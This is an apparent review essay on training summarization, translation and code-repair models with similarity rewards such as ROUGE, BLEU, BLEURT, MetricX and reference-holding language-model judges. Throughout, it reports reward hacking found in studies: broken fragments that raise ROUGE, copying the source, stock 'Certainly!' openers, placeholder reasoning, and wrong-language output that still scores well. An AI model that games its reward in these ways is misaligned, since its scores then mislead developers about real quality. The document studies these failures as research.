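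They compared this with ordinary training and with a mixture of the two. Five people rated each summary of 100 articles from 1 to 10:

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores received the worst ratings. Its summaries tended to trail off into short, broken sentences. One, about a Formula 1 race, starts well but later reads "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the ordinary model's more readable summary of the same article scored 41.58.

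The formula for ROUGE-L may explain why fragments raise the score. It is F = 2M/T, where M is the number of matching words and T is the combined length of the summary and the reference. Adding a word that has probability q of extending the match changes the expected score to 2(M + q)/(T + 1), which is higher than F whenever q > F/2. At a score of 0.39, any word with more than about a 20% chance of matching raises the expected score, and common words like "in" and "the" may well match that often. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The resulting summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

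Mixing in the ordinary loss fixed the readability problem, because that loss penalizes improbable word sequences. Some of the ROUGE gain was lost, but human raters scored the mixture highest of the three. Limiting what the reward can influence also helps contain the damage. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) used reinforcement learning to select sentences for a second component to rewrite. On 100 articles, human judges ranked the resulting summaries above those of an earlier model for both relevance and readability.

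A more basic problem is that training applies these scores to single outputs, where they are less reliable than as averages over a test set. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared several scores with human ratings of 2,500 summaries, five for each of 500 news articles. Across individual summaries, the versions of ROUGE correlated with the ratings at only 0.26 to 0.29. Böhm and colleagues counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it ranked in the top two for its article. Only about 40% of the summaries that ROUGE identified as good met that standard, compared with 42% and 44% for two embedding similarities.

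### How little the reward moved translation models

Another possible explanation for the translation results is that the reward hardly affected the model. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) trained a German-to-English model on a BLEU reward, and its BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, BLEU rose to 30.72.

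A constant reward can change a model through sampling. Suppose the model gives its most probable word a probability of 0.6 and there is no baseline. In 60% of samples the model picks that word, and the word's score rises by 0.4 units. In the other 40% it falls by 0.6. These changes average out to zero, but if the model samples each context only a few times, the score will rise more often than it falls. Choshen and colleagues found that the most probable words gained probability in this way, which they call the peakiness effect. When they subtracted a baseline that brought the average reward to zero, the model stopped learning. Earlier work on language models had found that concentrating a model's choices can by itself improve its evaluation scores.

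They also simulated choosing one word from a vocabulary of 30,715, with a reward of 2 for the correct word, 1 for the ten words the model initially ranked highest, and 0 for the rest. The correct word became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it had started second. If it started below fourth, its probability barely changed even after a million steps, because the model almost never sampled it. In the real translation system, when the model's first choice was wrong, the correct word was fourth or lower about half the time.

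It is less clear how far this applies to other systems. Google's team subtracted the average reward of each group of samples, so a constant reward would have had no effect in their set-up, and peakiness alone is a less likely explanation for their BLEU gain. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) reported a record result on a standard Chinese-to-English test in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, although they too found the training unstable. Choshen and colleagues do show that a rise in BLEU after training on BLEU doesn't by itself prove that the model learned from the reward. Proving that also requires a comparison with a reward that carries no information.

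### Training on BLEURT

A learned metric might make a better reward if the trouble lay in counting matching words. BLEURT is a neural network that compares a translation with the reference. Its developers first trained it to predict several automatic scores, including BLEU, and then tuned it on human ratings from translation contests. In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) used BLEURT as the reward to train models that translate from four languages into English.

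They used a simpler procedure than REINFORCE. The model produces ten candidate translations, BLEURT scores them, and training widens the gap between the model's scores for the best and the worst:

loss = max(0, m − s(best) + s(worst))

Here s is the model's own score for a candidate, and the margin m grows with the difference between the two BLEURT scores. The loss is zero once the model scores the better candidate at least m higher than the other.

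| Into English from | BLEU before | BLEU after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 30.21 | 28.94 | 0.167 | 0.195 |
| Romanian | 34.11 | 34.17 | 0.069 | 0.077 |
| Russian | 34.20 | 33.07 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Japanese | 28.81 | 20.75 | 0.154 | 0.202 |

BLEURT improved in all four cases, but BLEU fell in three, including an eight-point drop for Japanese. The Japanese result could mean that the model had learned to exploit BLEURT, or that it had produced good translations worded differently from the reference.

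Shu and colleagues asked crowd workers to compare translations from German, Russian and Japanese. Each pair of models had 50 comparisons per language, and three workers judged each comparison. Most comparisons were ties. Across the three languages, the BLEURT-trained model beat the original on adequacy, or faithfulness to the meaning, in 24% of comparisons and lost in 22%. On fluency it won 21% and lost 21%. On coverage, or how much of the content the translation keeps, it won 23% and lost 17%. For Japanese alone, it won 26% and lost 29% on adequacy, but won slightly more often than it lost on fluency and coverage.

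So the workers did not notice the collapse that BLEU indicated for Japanese, or an improvement as large as BLEURT's 31% rise. Shu and colleagues conclude that training on BLEURT tends to improve adequacy and coverage. The evidence for coverage is stronger, but a six-point lead in at most 150 comparisons is only about nine translations. On adequacy, the model they trained on BLEU had a bigger lead over the original model (26% to 16%) than the BLEURT-trained model did, although it lost narrowly when workers compared the two directly. The workers did not need to know the source language, so they mostly judged translations by comparing them with the reference, which makes their verdicts partly another measure of similarity.

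The researchers also read 40 translations whose BLEURT scores had risen sharply while their BLEU scores had fallen. They considered 25 better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. The better ones often used words closer in meaning to the reference. They also found that BLEURT could behave oddly with rare words, as in an example they constructed where replacing one wrong surname with another changed the score considerably.

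### Did these models copy?

Only the grader received the reference, so none of these models could see it while writing. A model might have remembered some references, because the same ones had served as targets during ordinary training. But the researchers measured the gains on texts held out from training, so verbatim recall of training references is unlikely to explain the gains.

Choshen and colleagues note that some translation software adds the reference to the model's own samples during reward training. The reference gets the top score, which gives the model a good example to learn from when its own attempts are all poor. They also cite a warning that this can make training unstable by pulling the model towards sentences to which it assigns very low probability. Even then, the model has no reference to copy once training is over.

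Copying the source gains little in translation but can score well in summarization. The usual test is "lead-3", a summary made up of an article's first three sentences. Paulus and colleagues report a ROUGE-1 of 39.2 for lead-3 on news articles, compared with 38.30 for their model with ordinary training. Their ROUGE-trained model's summary of the Formula 1 article begins almost word for word like the article itself. But the ordinary model also borrowed heavily from the same sentences, and a single example cannot show that the reward increased copying.

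Some earlier summarizers were trained with rewards that encouraged copying more directly. Böhm and colleagues mention systems whose reward could be the ROUGE overlap between the summary and the article itself, which removed the need for a reference. They also describe how Kryscinski and colleagues tried the opposite in 2018, with an early novelty bonus that rewarded words that did not occur in the article. The resulting summaries scored below the best systems of the time on both ROUGE and human ratings.

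The most useful comparison is with a model whose reward had nothing to do with a reference. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed people four summaries of the same text and asked them to pick the best. They trained a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and used its predictions as the reward for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. To stop the policy from drifting into text that the reward model could not judge, they subtracted a penalty:

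reward = r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here r is the reward model's score for summary y of text x, and π and ρ are the probabilities that the trained policy and the original model assign to y. The further a summary is from what the original model would have written, the larger the penalty. This version was trained without the dataset's reference summaries.

After training on 60,000 human choices, the policy had become what the researchers call a "smart copier". It copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. It usually started with a news article's first three words (77.6% of the time), but rarely did so when the article opened with a label or other preamble (1.4%). The original model had also skipped preambles, so training may not have taught the policy to do this.

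Ziegler and colleagues told the raters to penalize inaccuracy and repetition. They did not tell them to penalize copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. When the researchers checked 30 news summaries from each model, 29 of the copying model's summaries made only claims that the article supported, compared with 19 from a model trained on the references. The original model had sometimes copied, and because those copies were accurate, training reinforced copying.

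The researchers acknowledge that this explanation is incomplete. Raters preferred the copier to the human-written references for 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts, which suggests that they weren't applying the researchers' intended standard. Some may have checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. On the Reddit task, raters chose the same summary as the researchers only 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Raters also preferred plain lead-3 to the trained copier, by 60% to 40% on news.

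The starting point also mattered. When Ziegler and colleagues first trained the model on reference summaries and then applied the same kind of human feedback, it copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit posts and 30% on news. It was also less accurate, with 20 of 30 news summaries fully supported. A model can therefore learn to copy without a similarity reward, under any reward that favours accuracy and does not penalise reusing the source, especially if it already copies occasionally. The better-documented failure of this period's ROUGE rewards is the broken text that Paulus and colleagues found.

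### From references to human preferences

Böhm and colleagues had already trained a network on their 2,500 rated summaries to predict a summary's rating from the article and the summary, without a reference. Summarizers trained with these predictions as the reward got higher human ratings than those trained on ROUGE.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI then repeated the preference experiment with larger models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They supervised the raters more closely, giving them detailed instructions, answering their questions in a shared chat room and monitoring their choices. Raters now agreed with the researchers 77% of the time when choosing between two summaries. The policy started from a model trained on the Reddit references. The reward model learned from pairs of summaries, treating the difference between its two scores as the log odds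 that a person would prefer the first, so a difference of 1 means a 73% chance.

Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate the references. Copying did not become dominant as it had in the previous experiment. Stiennon and colleagues measured copying by the share of a summary's two-word sequences that also appear in the post. Human feedback lowered this share from 48.9% to 46.0% for their 6.7-billion-parameter model but raised it from 49.0% to 53.3% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

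They also compared ROUGE with three reward models trained on human preferences, using best-of-n selection. Each metric picked the highest-scoring of up to 2,048 summaries of a post, and people compared that summary with the reference. Quality peaked at fewer samples with ROUGE than with any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower level. Beyond that peak, choosing from more samples made the summaries worse.

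This selection is mild compared with what training can do. A standard measure of how far best-of-n selection shifts a model's outputs is:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For 8 samples it is 1.2, and for 2,048 it is 6.6. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, the researchers pushed one policy to about 250. ROUGE was thus already failing as a guide under fairly light optimization. It also became less informative as the models improved, agreeing with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained on references, but only about 50%, no better than chance, on summaries from the model trained on human feedback.

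The references were part of the problem. On news articles, raters gave lead-3 an average of 6.23 out of 7 and the references 5.54. Some of that gap came from length, but after adjusting for it, the researchers still put lead-3 slightly ahead, at 5.68. They examined 20 cases in which a rater had strongly preferred lead-3. The reference left out a key point in 13 of them and included information not in the article in 10. The news sites had written the references as highlights for readers who could already see the headline. A model rewarded for matching them could earn more reward by making statements that its source does not support.

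Reward models also have limits. As Stiennon and colleagues optimized policies more strongly against an earlier version of their reward model, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until people preferred the summaries with lower predicted scores. Preference rewards also require a lot of labor and computing. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of raters' time, and reinforcement learning for the larger model took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor.

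## 2025 and 2026: similarity rewards for large language models

Reward models became the usual way to train language models to follow instructions, but in 2025 several groups went back to similarity scores, partly because they were faster and cheaper. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that a fast BLEU program scored an answer in 0.0008 seconds, while a reward model with 8 billion parameters took 0.0393 seconds. The reward model also needs human preference data, whereas the team had four language models write reference answers to 50,000 prompts for about $352 in total.

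Running tests on code also takes a lot of time. *Nemotron-Cascade*, which describes how NVIDIA trained a family of reasoning models, reports that checking one batch of 1,024 competition programs took almost 20 minutes. Overlapping the checks with other work cut this to 7 minutes. According to the same paper, earlier projects that ran patches for real software during training had only about 10,000 problems to train on. Wei and colleagues, who compared patches with the developers' own, could choose their problems from about 11 million merged code changes.

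Partial credit also matters because nearly all of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which favours outputs that score above their group's average. If every output in a group gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. This often happens with a pass-or-fail check on a hard problem, because every attempt fails. A similarity score usually still ranks the failed attempts.

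### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

Chang and colleagues first checked whether BLEU scores match people's preferences between chatbot answers. They used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models, and left out ties. They had other language models write reference answers, then used BLEU to pick whichever of the two answers overlapped more with the references.

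| Grader | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model | 60.9% |
| Always choose the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

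(The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model.)

BLEU, a formula from 2002, therefore came within about three points of two strong reward models. One prompt asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. BLEU gave 0.18 to an answer with the correct figure of 6.1 billion and 0.10 to one with the incorrect figure of 6.955 billion. A good reference contains the right number and the right headings, so a correct answer tends to share more word sequences with it and score higher, even though BLEU cannot check facts.

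Agreement rose as the team added references, up to five. Some of this rise may be due to better references rather than more of them, because the team started with references from Gemini and DeepSeek and added Claude's fourth. BLEU agreed less with users when the references and answers differed more in length (a correlation of −0.78). Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers being scored, and Claude's were 1.6 times as long. On a larger set of 18,219 comparisons, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning.

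For training, Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts that already had reference answers, slightly under half of them written by people. They kept the 5,000 prompts on which the model's own answers had the lowest BLEU. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the reward was BLEU against a reference the model could not see. They compared this with a reward from the smaller reward model, a random reward, and ordinary training to imitate the references. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, graded the resulting models' answers to four sets of difficult user requests. The table shows the averages.

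| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Imitation, one pass over the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward, 1,250 steps | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model, 1,250 steps | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

The BLEU reward did almost as well as the reward model on the larger Qwen model, somewhat worse on the smaller one and slightly better on Llama. The random reward is an important control because Choshen and colleagues had found that a translation model could improve just as much when every output earned the same reward. Here the random reward barely helped one model and made the other worse, so the gains came from BLEU.

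With the same number of training steps, imitation beat the BLEU reward by 1.2 and 3.9 points on the two Qwen models and tied with it on Llama. A developer who already has the references could train on them directly instead. Chang and colleagues point out that the two methods work too differently for any comparison to be strictly fair.

Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model without knowing which version produced which answer. One judged the BLEU-trained version at least as good as the reward-model version in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. These figures include ties, so the second judge preferred the reward-model version in 47.5% and may have preferred it more often than the BLEU-trained version. An automatic fact-checker that looks up claims on the web scored the BLEU-trained version highest on two of three question sets and about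 the same as the reward-model version on the third.

The choice of prompts had a large effect. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, the larger Qwen model's average rose from 34.3 to 45.3 after training on the prompts where its BLEU had been lowest, and to 40.7 after training on random prompts. Training on prompts where its BLEU was already high lowered the average to 33.4, perhaps because the model had little left to learn from those prompts except the exact wording.

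The result also depended on the references. With Gemini's references, the model reached only 34.6, almost no improvement. Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens (words or parts of words), but the model could write at most 512 during training, so it often couldn't match their length.

After training on BLEU, the two Qwen models opened 27.1% and 51.6% of their answers with "Certainly!", which looked like reward hacking. But the word occurs in under 1% of the references, so the models didn't learn it by copying them. The versions trained with a reward model often opened with "Sure!", and Chang and colleagues think GRPO amplified a tendency already present in the Qwen models.

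*Shaping Explanations* (2025) suggests that matching meaning can make a better reward than matching words. It trained models to write teaching explanations and ranked the models by Elo rating, which is calculated from pairwise comparisons. The model trained with a ROUGE reward scored 40.3 points above the baseline, and the model trained with an embedding reward scored another 47.3 points higher. Under the usual Elo formula, a 47-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons. Adding ROUGE to the embedding reward lowered the rating by 12.1 points.

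### Comparing patches instead of whole files

For most chatbot prompts, a response that repeated the prompt would have a very low BLEU score. In bug fixing, the source is nearly the same text as the reference, so comparing patches rather than whole files guards against rewarding copies, as in the example of the 100-line file. Wei and colleagues' reward is the matching ratio between the model's patch and the developers' patch, or −1 if the format is wrong.

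They started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and trained it for 1,600 steps, with 512 outputs per step. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. When given the right files and one attempt per problem, the model fixed 5.4% before training and 34.8% afterwards.

Much of this gain came from learning the answer format. Only 12.2% of the original model's answers had a valid format, compared with 95.6% after training. A better comparison is with a version of the same model that Wei and colleagues trained to imitate worked solutions based on the same code changes. Its answers had a valid format 96.2% of the time, but it fixed only 29.6% of the problems. The model trained with the similarity reward fixed 5.2 percentage points more, and formatting cannot explain that difference.

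Their best-known result, 41.0%, comes from a larger system that writes 500 patches for each problem and uses tests to choose one. The similarity reward removed the need to run code during training, but the final system still ran it.

The model also improved at tasks it had not trained on. Its score on a mathematics test rose from 63.2 to 73.7, though only from 70.9 to 73.7 when Wei and colleagues ignored the required answer format. Its score on a test of predicting a program's input from its output rose from 60.5 to 71.6. Imitating how developers write patches would not obviously help with either test, so the model seems to have learned something more general about reasoning.

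To test whether partial credit mattered, Wei and colleagues trained another version with a reward of 1 for an exact match with the developers' patch and 0 for any other correctly formatted answer. It learned the format about as well but was worse at fixing bugs, and its average reward was still close to zero at the end of training. Developers can write the same fix in many ways, so most groups of sixteen attempts probably contained no exact match, and the model had nothing to learn from beyond the format.

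Models learned one shortcut from the data rather than the reward. In earlier experiments, the team gave them only the files that the developers had changed, so the models learned to edit every file. The team then added relevant files that needed no changes.

### Word overlap or judged similarity

NVIDIA's team built on this reward but asked Kimi-Dev-72B, an open language model for programming, whether the two patches were similar in meaning. The reward was the probability the model gave to "yes".

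| The model's patch | Reward |
|---|---|
| Identical to the developers' patch | 1 |
| Leaves the original code unchanged | 0 |
| Cannot be parsed | −1 |
| Anything else | Probability that the judge answers "yes" |

The reward of 0 explicitly guards against the unedited copy, but a copy still scores higher than a broken patch. If fifteen of sixteen attempts are unusable and the other leaves the code unchanged, the copy's reward is 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average, and GRPO strongly reinforces it. The copy loses this advantage once the model regularly writes patches that somewhat resemble the reference.

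The team compared the judge's score with word overlap, starting from an unfinished model with 14 billion parameters. They also tried setting every similarity below 0.5 to zero. The table shows the percentage of problems fixed in one attempt or in at least one of four attempts, first with the correct files in the prompt and then with four files found by a search.

| Reward | Correct files, one attempt | Correct files, four attempts | Search, one attempt | Search, four attempts |
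|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on patches | 41.7 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 54.4 |
| Word overlap | 42.6 | 57.0 | 41.2 | 54.0 |
| Word overlap, below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.8 | 58.0 | 41.6 | 55.2 |
| Judged similarity | 43.0 | 58.6 | 42.3 | 56.4 |
| Judged similarity, below 0.5 set to 0 | 42.9 | 57.0 | 42.1 | 56.8 |

Judged similarity did better than word overlap in all four columns, but by only 0.4 and 1.1 points for single attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, 0.4 points is two problems.

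Setting low scores to zero improved the word-overlap results in all four columns, by 0.2 to 1.2 points, but made three of the four judged-similarity results slightly worse. The team bases its warning about low word overlap on these results. The warning makes sense, since a patch might have an overlap of 0.3 because it is half right or because it fixes the bug in another way. The differences are small, though, so they are weak evidence for a cutoff at exactly 0.5.

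### Lexical, learned and mixed rewards in translation

In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models to translate between Chinese and English with three different rewards. The first was BLEU, which measures word overlap, and the second was COMETKiwi, a learned metric related to COMET that needs only the source and the translation. The third was the sum of the two. A correctly formatted answer received 1 plus its score, and a badly formatted one received −3.

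They also measured the results with XCOMET, a learned metric that none of the rewards included. These are the scores for the model with 7 billion parameters:

| Direction | Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | None | 18.23 | 68.27 | 84.99 |
| | BLEU | 23.56 | 65.35 | 82.12 |
| | COMETKiwi | 16.62 | 71.66 | 86.07 |
| | Both | 23.98 | 70.81 | 86.17 |
| English to Chinese | None | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
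| | BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| | COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| | Both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

When the model translated Chinese into English, training with the BLEU reward raised BLEU by more than five points but lowered both learned metrics below their values before training. Feng and colleagues found that these translations were more literal and sometimes lost nuance. The model became better at predicting the reference's wording without becoming better at conveying the meaning. It wasn't copying from the source, since Chinese words would match almost nothing in an English reference.

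The COMETKiwi reward had the opposite effect, and it lowered BLEU by eight points for translation into Chinese. XCOMET scores improved, but XCOMET belongs to the same family of metrics as COMETKiwi and may share some of its weaknesses.

Training with the mixed reward produced higher BLEU scores than training with the BLEU reward, in both translation directions and also for a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. This may be because BLEU is weak on single sentences, where several translations may all score close to zero even though a learned metric can still separate them by quality.

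Reward hacking also occurred without copying. Feng and colleagues' format rule required models to write out their reasoning before translating, but Llama models and the translation-focused Tower models often filled the reasoning section with placeholder text.

Mixing scores does not always help. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) compared rewards for translation between Tibetan and Chinese. A reward combining embedding similarity with a check for the correct language gave a semantic similarity of 0.7164. Replacing embedding similarity with BLEU gave 0.6375, and using both BLEU and embedding similarity gave 0.6175. The comparison favours the embedding reward because the test measured much the same thing.

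The language check was necessary because without it, the model often mixed Tibetan and Chinese in the same output. Some of this may have been source text left untranslated, which would be partial copying. An embedding reward would do little to discourage this if a word and its translation have similar embeddings.

### When the grader compares the output with the source

Some translation rewards use the source in place of a reference. Many languages have few professional translations to serve as references, but plenty of ordinary text. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, therefore trained models on text in one language at a time, using a version of MetricX that scores a translation against its source, from −25 (worst) to 0 (best).

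Here, the prompt contains the text that the grader compares with the output. An unedited copy of the source has exactly the right meaning, and Liu and colleagues report that a neural network grader of this kind gives it a perfect score. When they trained models on such scores alone, the models learned to repeat the source in some language pairs.

They also give four faulty translations of an English sentence about gymnastics that MetricX rated highly. The task was to translate it into Chinese.

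| Output | MetricX | Is it copying? |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence reworded in English | −3.08 | Yes, a near-copy left untranslated |
| A Korean translation | −2.36 | No, the wrong language |
| A Chinese translation given twice, with a label in between | −2.91 | No, the model repeats its own output |
| A Chinese translation with an invented claim about athletes' training | −2.05 | No, added content |

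A test for overlap with the source would catch an exact repeat and perhaps the reworded English sentence, but not the others. Google's later MetricX-25 also receives the names of the languages, so it should be better able to detect output in the wrong language.

The repair combines three scores. A program first identifies the output's language. If it is wrong, the reward is −25. Otherwise:

reward = MetricX score + 20 × word-alignment score

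The alignment score is meant to catch missing and invented content. A neural network turns every word of the source and the output into a vector, and the program pairs words whose vectors are similar enough in both directions. Precision is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the output, and recall is the number of pairs divided by the number of words in the source. The alignment score is the F1 of precision and recall.

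Suppose a source has 20 words. A complete 20-word translation scores 1 if every word is aligned with a source word. Adding ten invented words lowers precision to 20/30 and F1 to 0.8, which reduces the reward by 4 points. The MetricX scores of the four faulty translations differ by only about 1 point, so the alignment score can easily outweigh those differences.

Alignment was meant to reduce invented content, but it also encourages copying. A source word left untranslated is a near-perfect match for itself, so it can earn a high alignment score. Liu and colleagues found that this could produce models that mix the two languages, and that their language detector alone often missed such mixtures. They added a second program that finds and removes segments in another language before the alignment step.

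Liu and colleagues tested LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a multilingual model, on 1,414 language pairs, giving any output in the wrong language the minimum score on the learned metrics. With the full reward, the model's average XCOMET score rose from 64.97 to 71.34. A version of BLEU, calculated against references not used in training, rose from 17.27 to 19.49. The average rating from Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model that was also given the references, rose from 57.25 to 67.03. None of these three measures was part of the reward, and they would be unlikely to improve together if the model had mainly learned to exploit MetricX.

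### What limits copying in these experiments

The most important protection against copying is to hide the reference from the policy. Chang, Wei and Feng and their respective colleagues showed it only to the grader. Repeating the prompt also received little reward in their experiments. In Chang's and Feng's, the prompt and the reference had few words in common, and in Wei's, the reward compared patches. Liu and colleagues' initial reward had neither protection, and the models copied.

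A hidden reference might still be in the model's memory. When Wei and colleagues used an exact-match reward, the model could score above zero only by reproducing the developers' patch. Its average reward was near zero, which suggests that it rarely recalled a whole patch. It may still have recalled parts of patches, and rewards with partial credit may be better at encouraging this. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) deliberately encourages recall by rewarding a model for each part of a hidden passage that it reproduces, to help find out whether the passage was in its training data. It uses partial credit because exact matches alone would give the model too little to learn from.

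Short training also helps prevent copying, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the model's outputs. Chang and colleagues' main run used 5,000 prompts with eight outputs each, or 40,000 outputs. If a model reproduced its reference once in a million outputs, it would have about a 4% chance of doing so at least once in that run. The chance would rise to 56% over the 819,200 outputs that Wei and colleagues sampled. A single copy would not teach the model much, but the model could learn to copy in a longer run or if the form of copying were more common.

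Modern starting models also help, because a recent language model usually writes several readable answers to the same prompt, and the reward is mainly needed to choose among them. Earlier, Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain reinforcement learning to work from a random start, and Paulus and colleagues' ROUGE reward produced broken sentences. Chang and colleagues credit their success to better starting models, references and training algorithms. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of their starting models, first needed a round of imitation training on all 50,000 prompts.

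Liu and colleagues' results are consistent with this explanation. They trained on language pairs that their models translated poorly and saw copying only in certain languages. If a model can barely write a language, repeating the source may be among its better-scoring attempts.

None of these protections changes which answer scores highest. Good results from training with these rewards under particular conditions are therefore not evidence that the scores resist copying.

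### Correct answers that differ from the reference

When a model cannot copy the reference, the main problem is that correct answers that differ from it score lower. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward may discourage the model from exploring other fixes that work equally well. Suppose a bug has two equally good fixes, and developers use one in 60% of cases and the other in 40%. A patch has a similarity of 0.8 to a reference that uses the same fix and 0.2 to one that uses the other. A model that always writes the more common fix earns an average reward of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, while one that always writes the other earns 0.44. Training therefore pushes the model towards writing the common fix every time, although both work.

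The results from *Nemotron-Cascade* include a possible sign of this. With files found by search, the plain word-overlap reward raised the success rate for single attempts from 38.8% to 41.2%, but the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts fell from 54.4% to 54.0%. This could mean that the model's attempts had become more alike, though the drop is tiny, and both figures rose with the correct files.

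BLEU's brevity penalty also lowers the scores of short answers. A correct 20-word answer to a question with a 60-word reference can earn at most 13.5% of the full score, however well its words match. Mathematical answers are even harder to score this way, because two equal expressions can share hardly any symbols. Chang and colleagues name mathematics and multilingual tasks as weaknesses of their method.

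Similarity rewards can also credit faulty reasoning that uses the right words. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) tested a reward for medical reasoning that divides the number of distinct words shared with a reference explanation by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined, then penalizes repetition. The score ignores word order, so an explanation can name the right diseases and mechanisms, connect them wrongly and still score well. A reward based on known links between medical concepts worked better.

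## 2025 and 2026: language-model judges that hold a reference answer

Many developers now use a language model to compare outputs with references, because it can recognise a correct answer that an overlap score would mark down for its wording. This model, called the judge, reads the task, the output and a reference answer, then returns a score or a verdict. NVIDIA's patch reward is a narrow version of this, in which a model judges whether two patches are similar in meaning.

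*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark built on German public law exams, doesn't rely on textual similarity because two essays can make the same legal argument in very different words. Three judges from different developers each read the case, a reference solution and the essay, and the essay receives the median of their scores. The judges also grade three control answers for each case: the reference solution itself, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts of the case. The last control nearly copies the case text, so a high score for it would show that the judges reward copying.

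Judges that grade without a reference tend to be generous. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on responses to 5,000 prompts. Ratings of the same response varied between runs and clustered near the top of the scale, because most responses seem good when a judge sees them alone. Developers can also give the judge written criteria, but they often already have a reference answer.

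The reference should still get full marks from a judge. But if the judge also gives full marks to other correct answers, a policy has no reason to prefer the reference.

### One acceptable summary among many

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this by varying only the texts they gave a judge. They used machine-written news summaries in which people had labelled each sentence for factual errors. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked 320 faulty and 312 correct sentences for errors. They gave it the summary alone, or with the article, a human-written reference summary, or both.

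The judge read each summary three times, and a sentence counted as flagged if any reading produced a complaint about it. A smaller language model matched each complaint to a sentence. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty sentences that the judge flagged and the share of correct sentences that it did not flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Shown with the summary | Faulty sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
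|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The reference on its own did not help. The small drop from 0.565 to 0.552 could be chance, but the result in the last row is less likely to be. Adding a correct reference summary to the article more than doubled the share of correct sentences that the judge flagged, and two repeat runs gave almost the same results.

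Kumar and colleagues think this happens because a reference summary covers only some of what the article reports. Suppose an article describes a council vote, its cost and a protest outside, and the reference mentions only the vote and the cost. If a summary accurately mentions the protest, the judge flags it as an error because the reference doesn't support it. The judge can accept different wording but still penalises a different choice of facts. In training, this would push a policy towards the reference's selection of facts, even if the policy never copied a sentence.

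It is less clear why the judge kept relying on the reference when it also had the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that comparing two short summaries is easier than searching a long article for the relevant passage, but they did not test this explanation separately. Their result comes from only one collection of summaries and one judge model.

### Questions with one right answer

The same researchers found the opposite on questions with a single correct answer. They gave the judge 500 pairs of answers, each pairing a correct answer with an invented one. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with background text that contained the answer, and 0.645 with neither. Adding the reference to the background text raised balanced accuracy by 0.051 over the background text alone.

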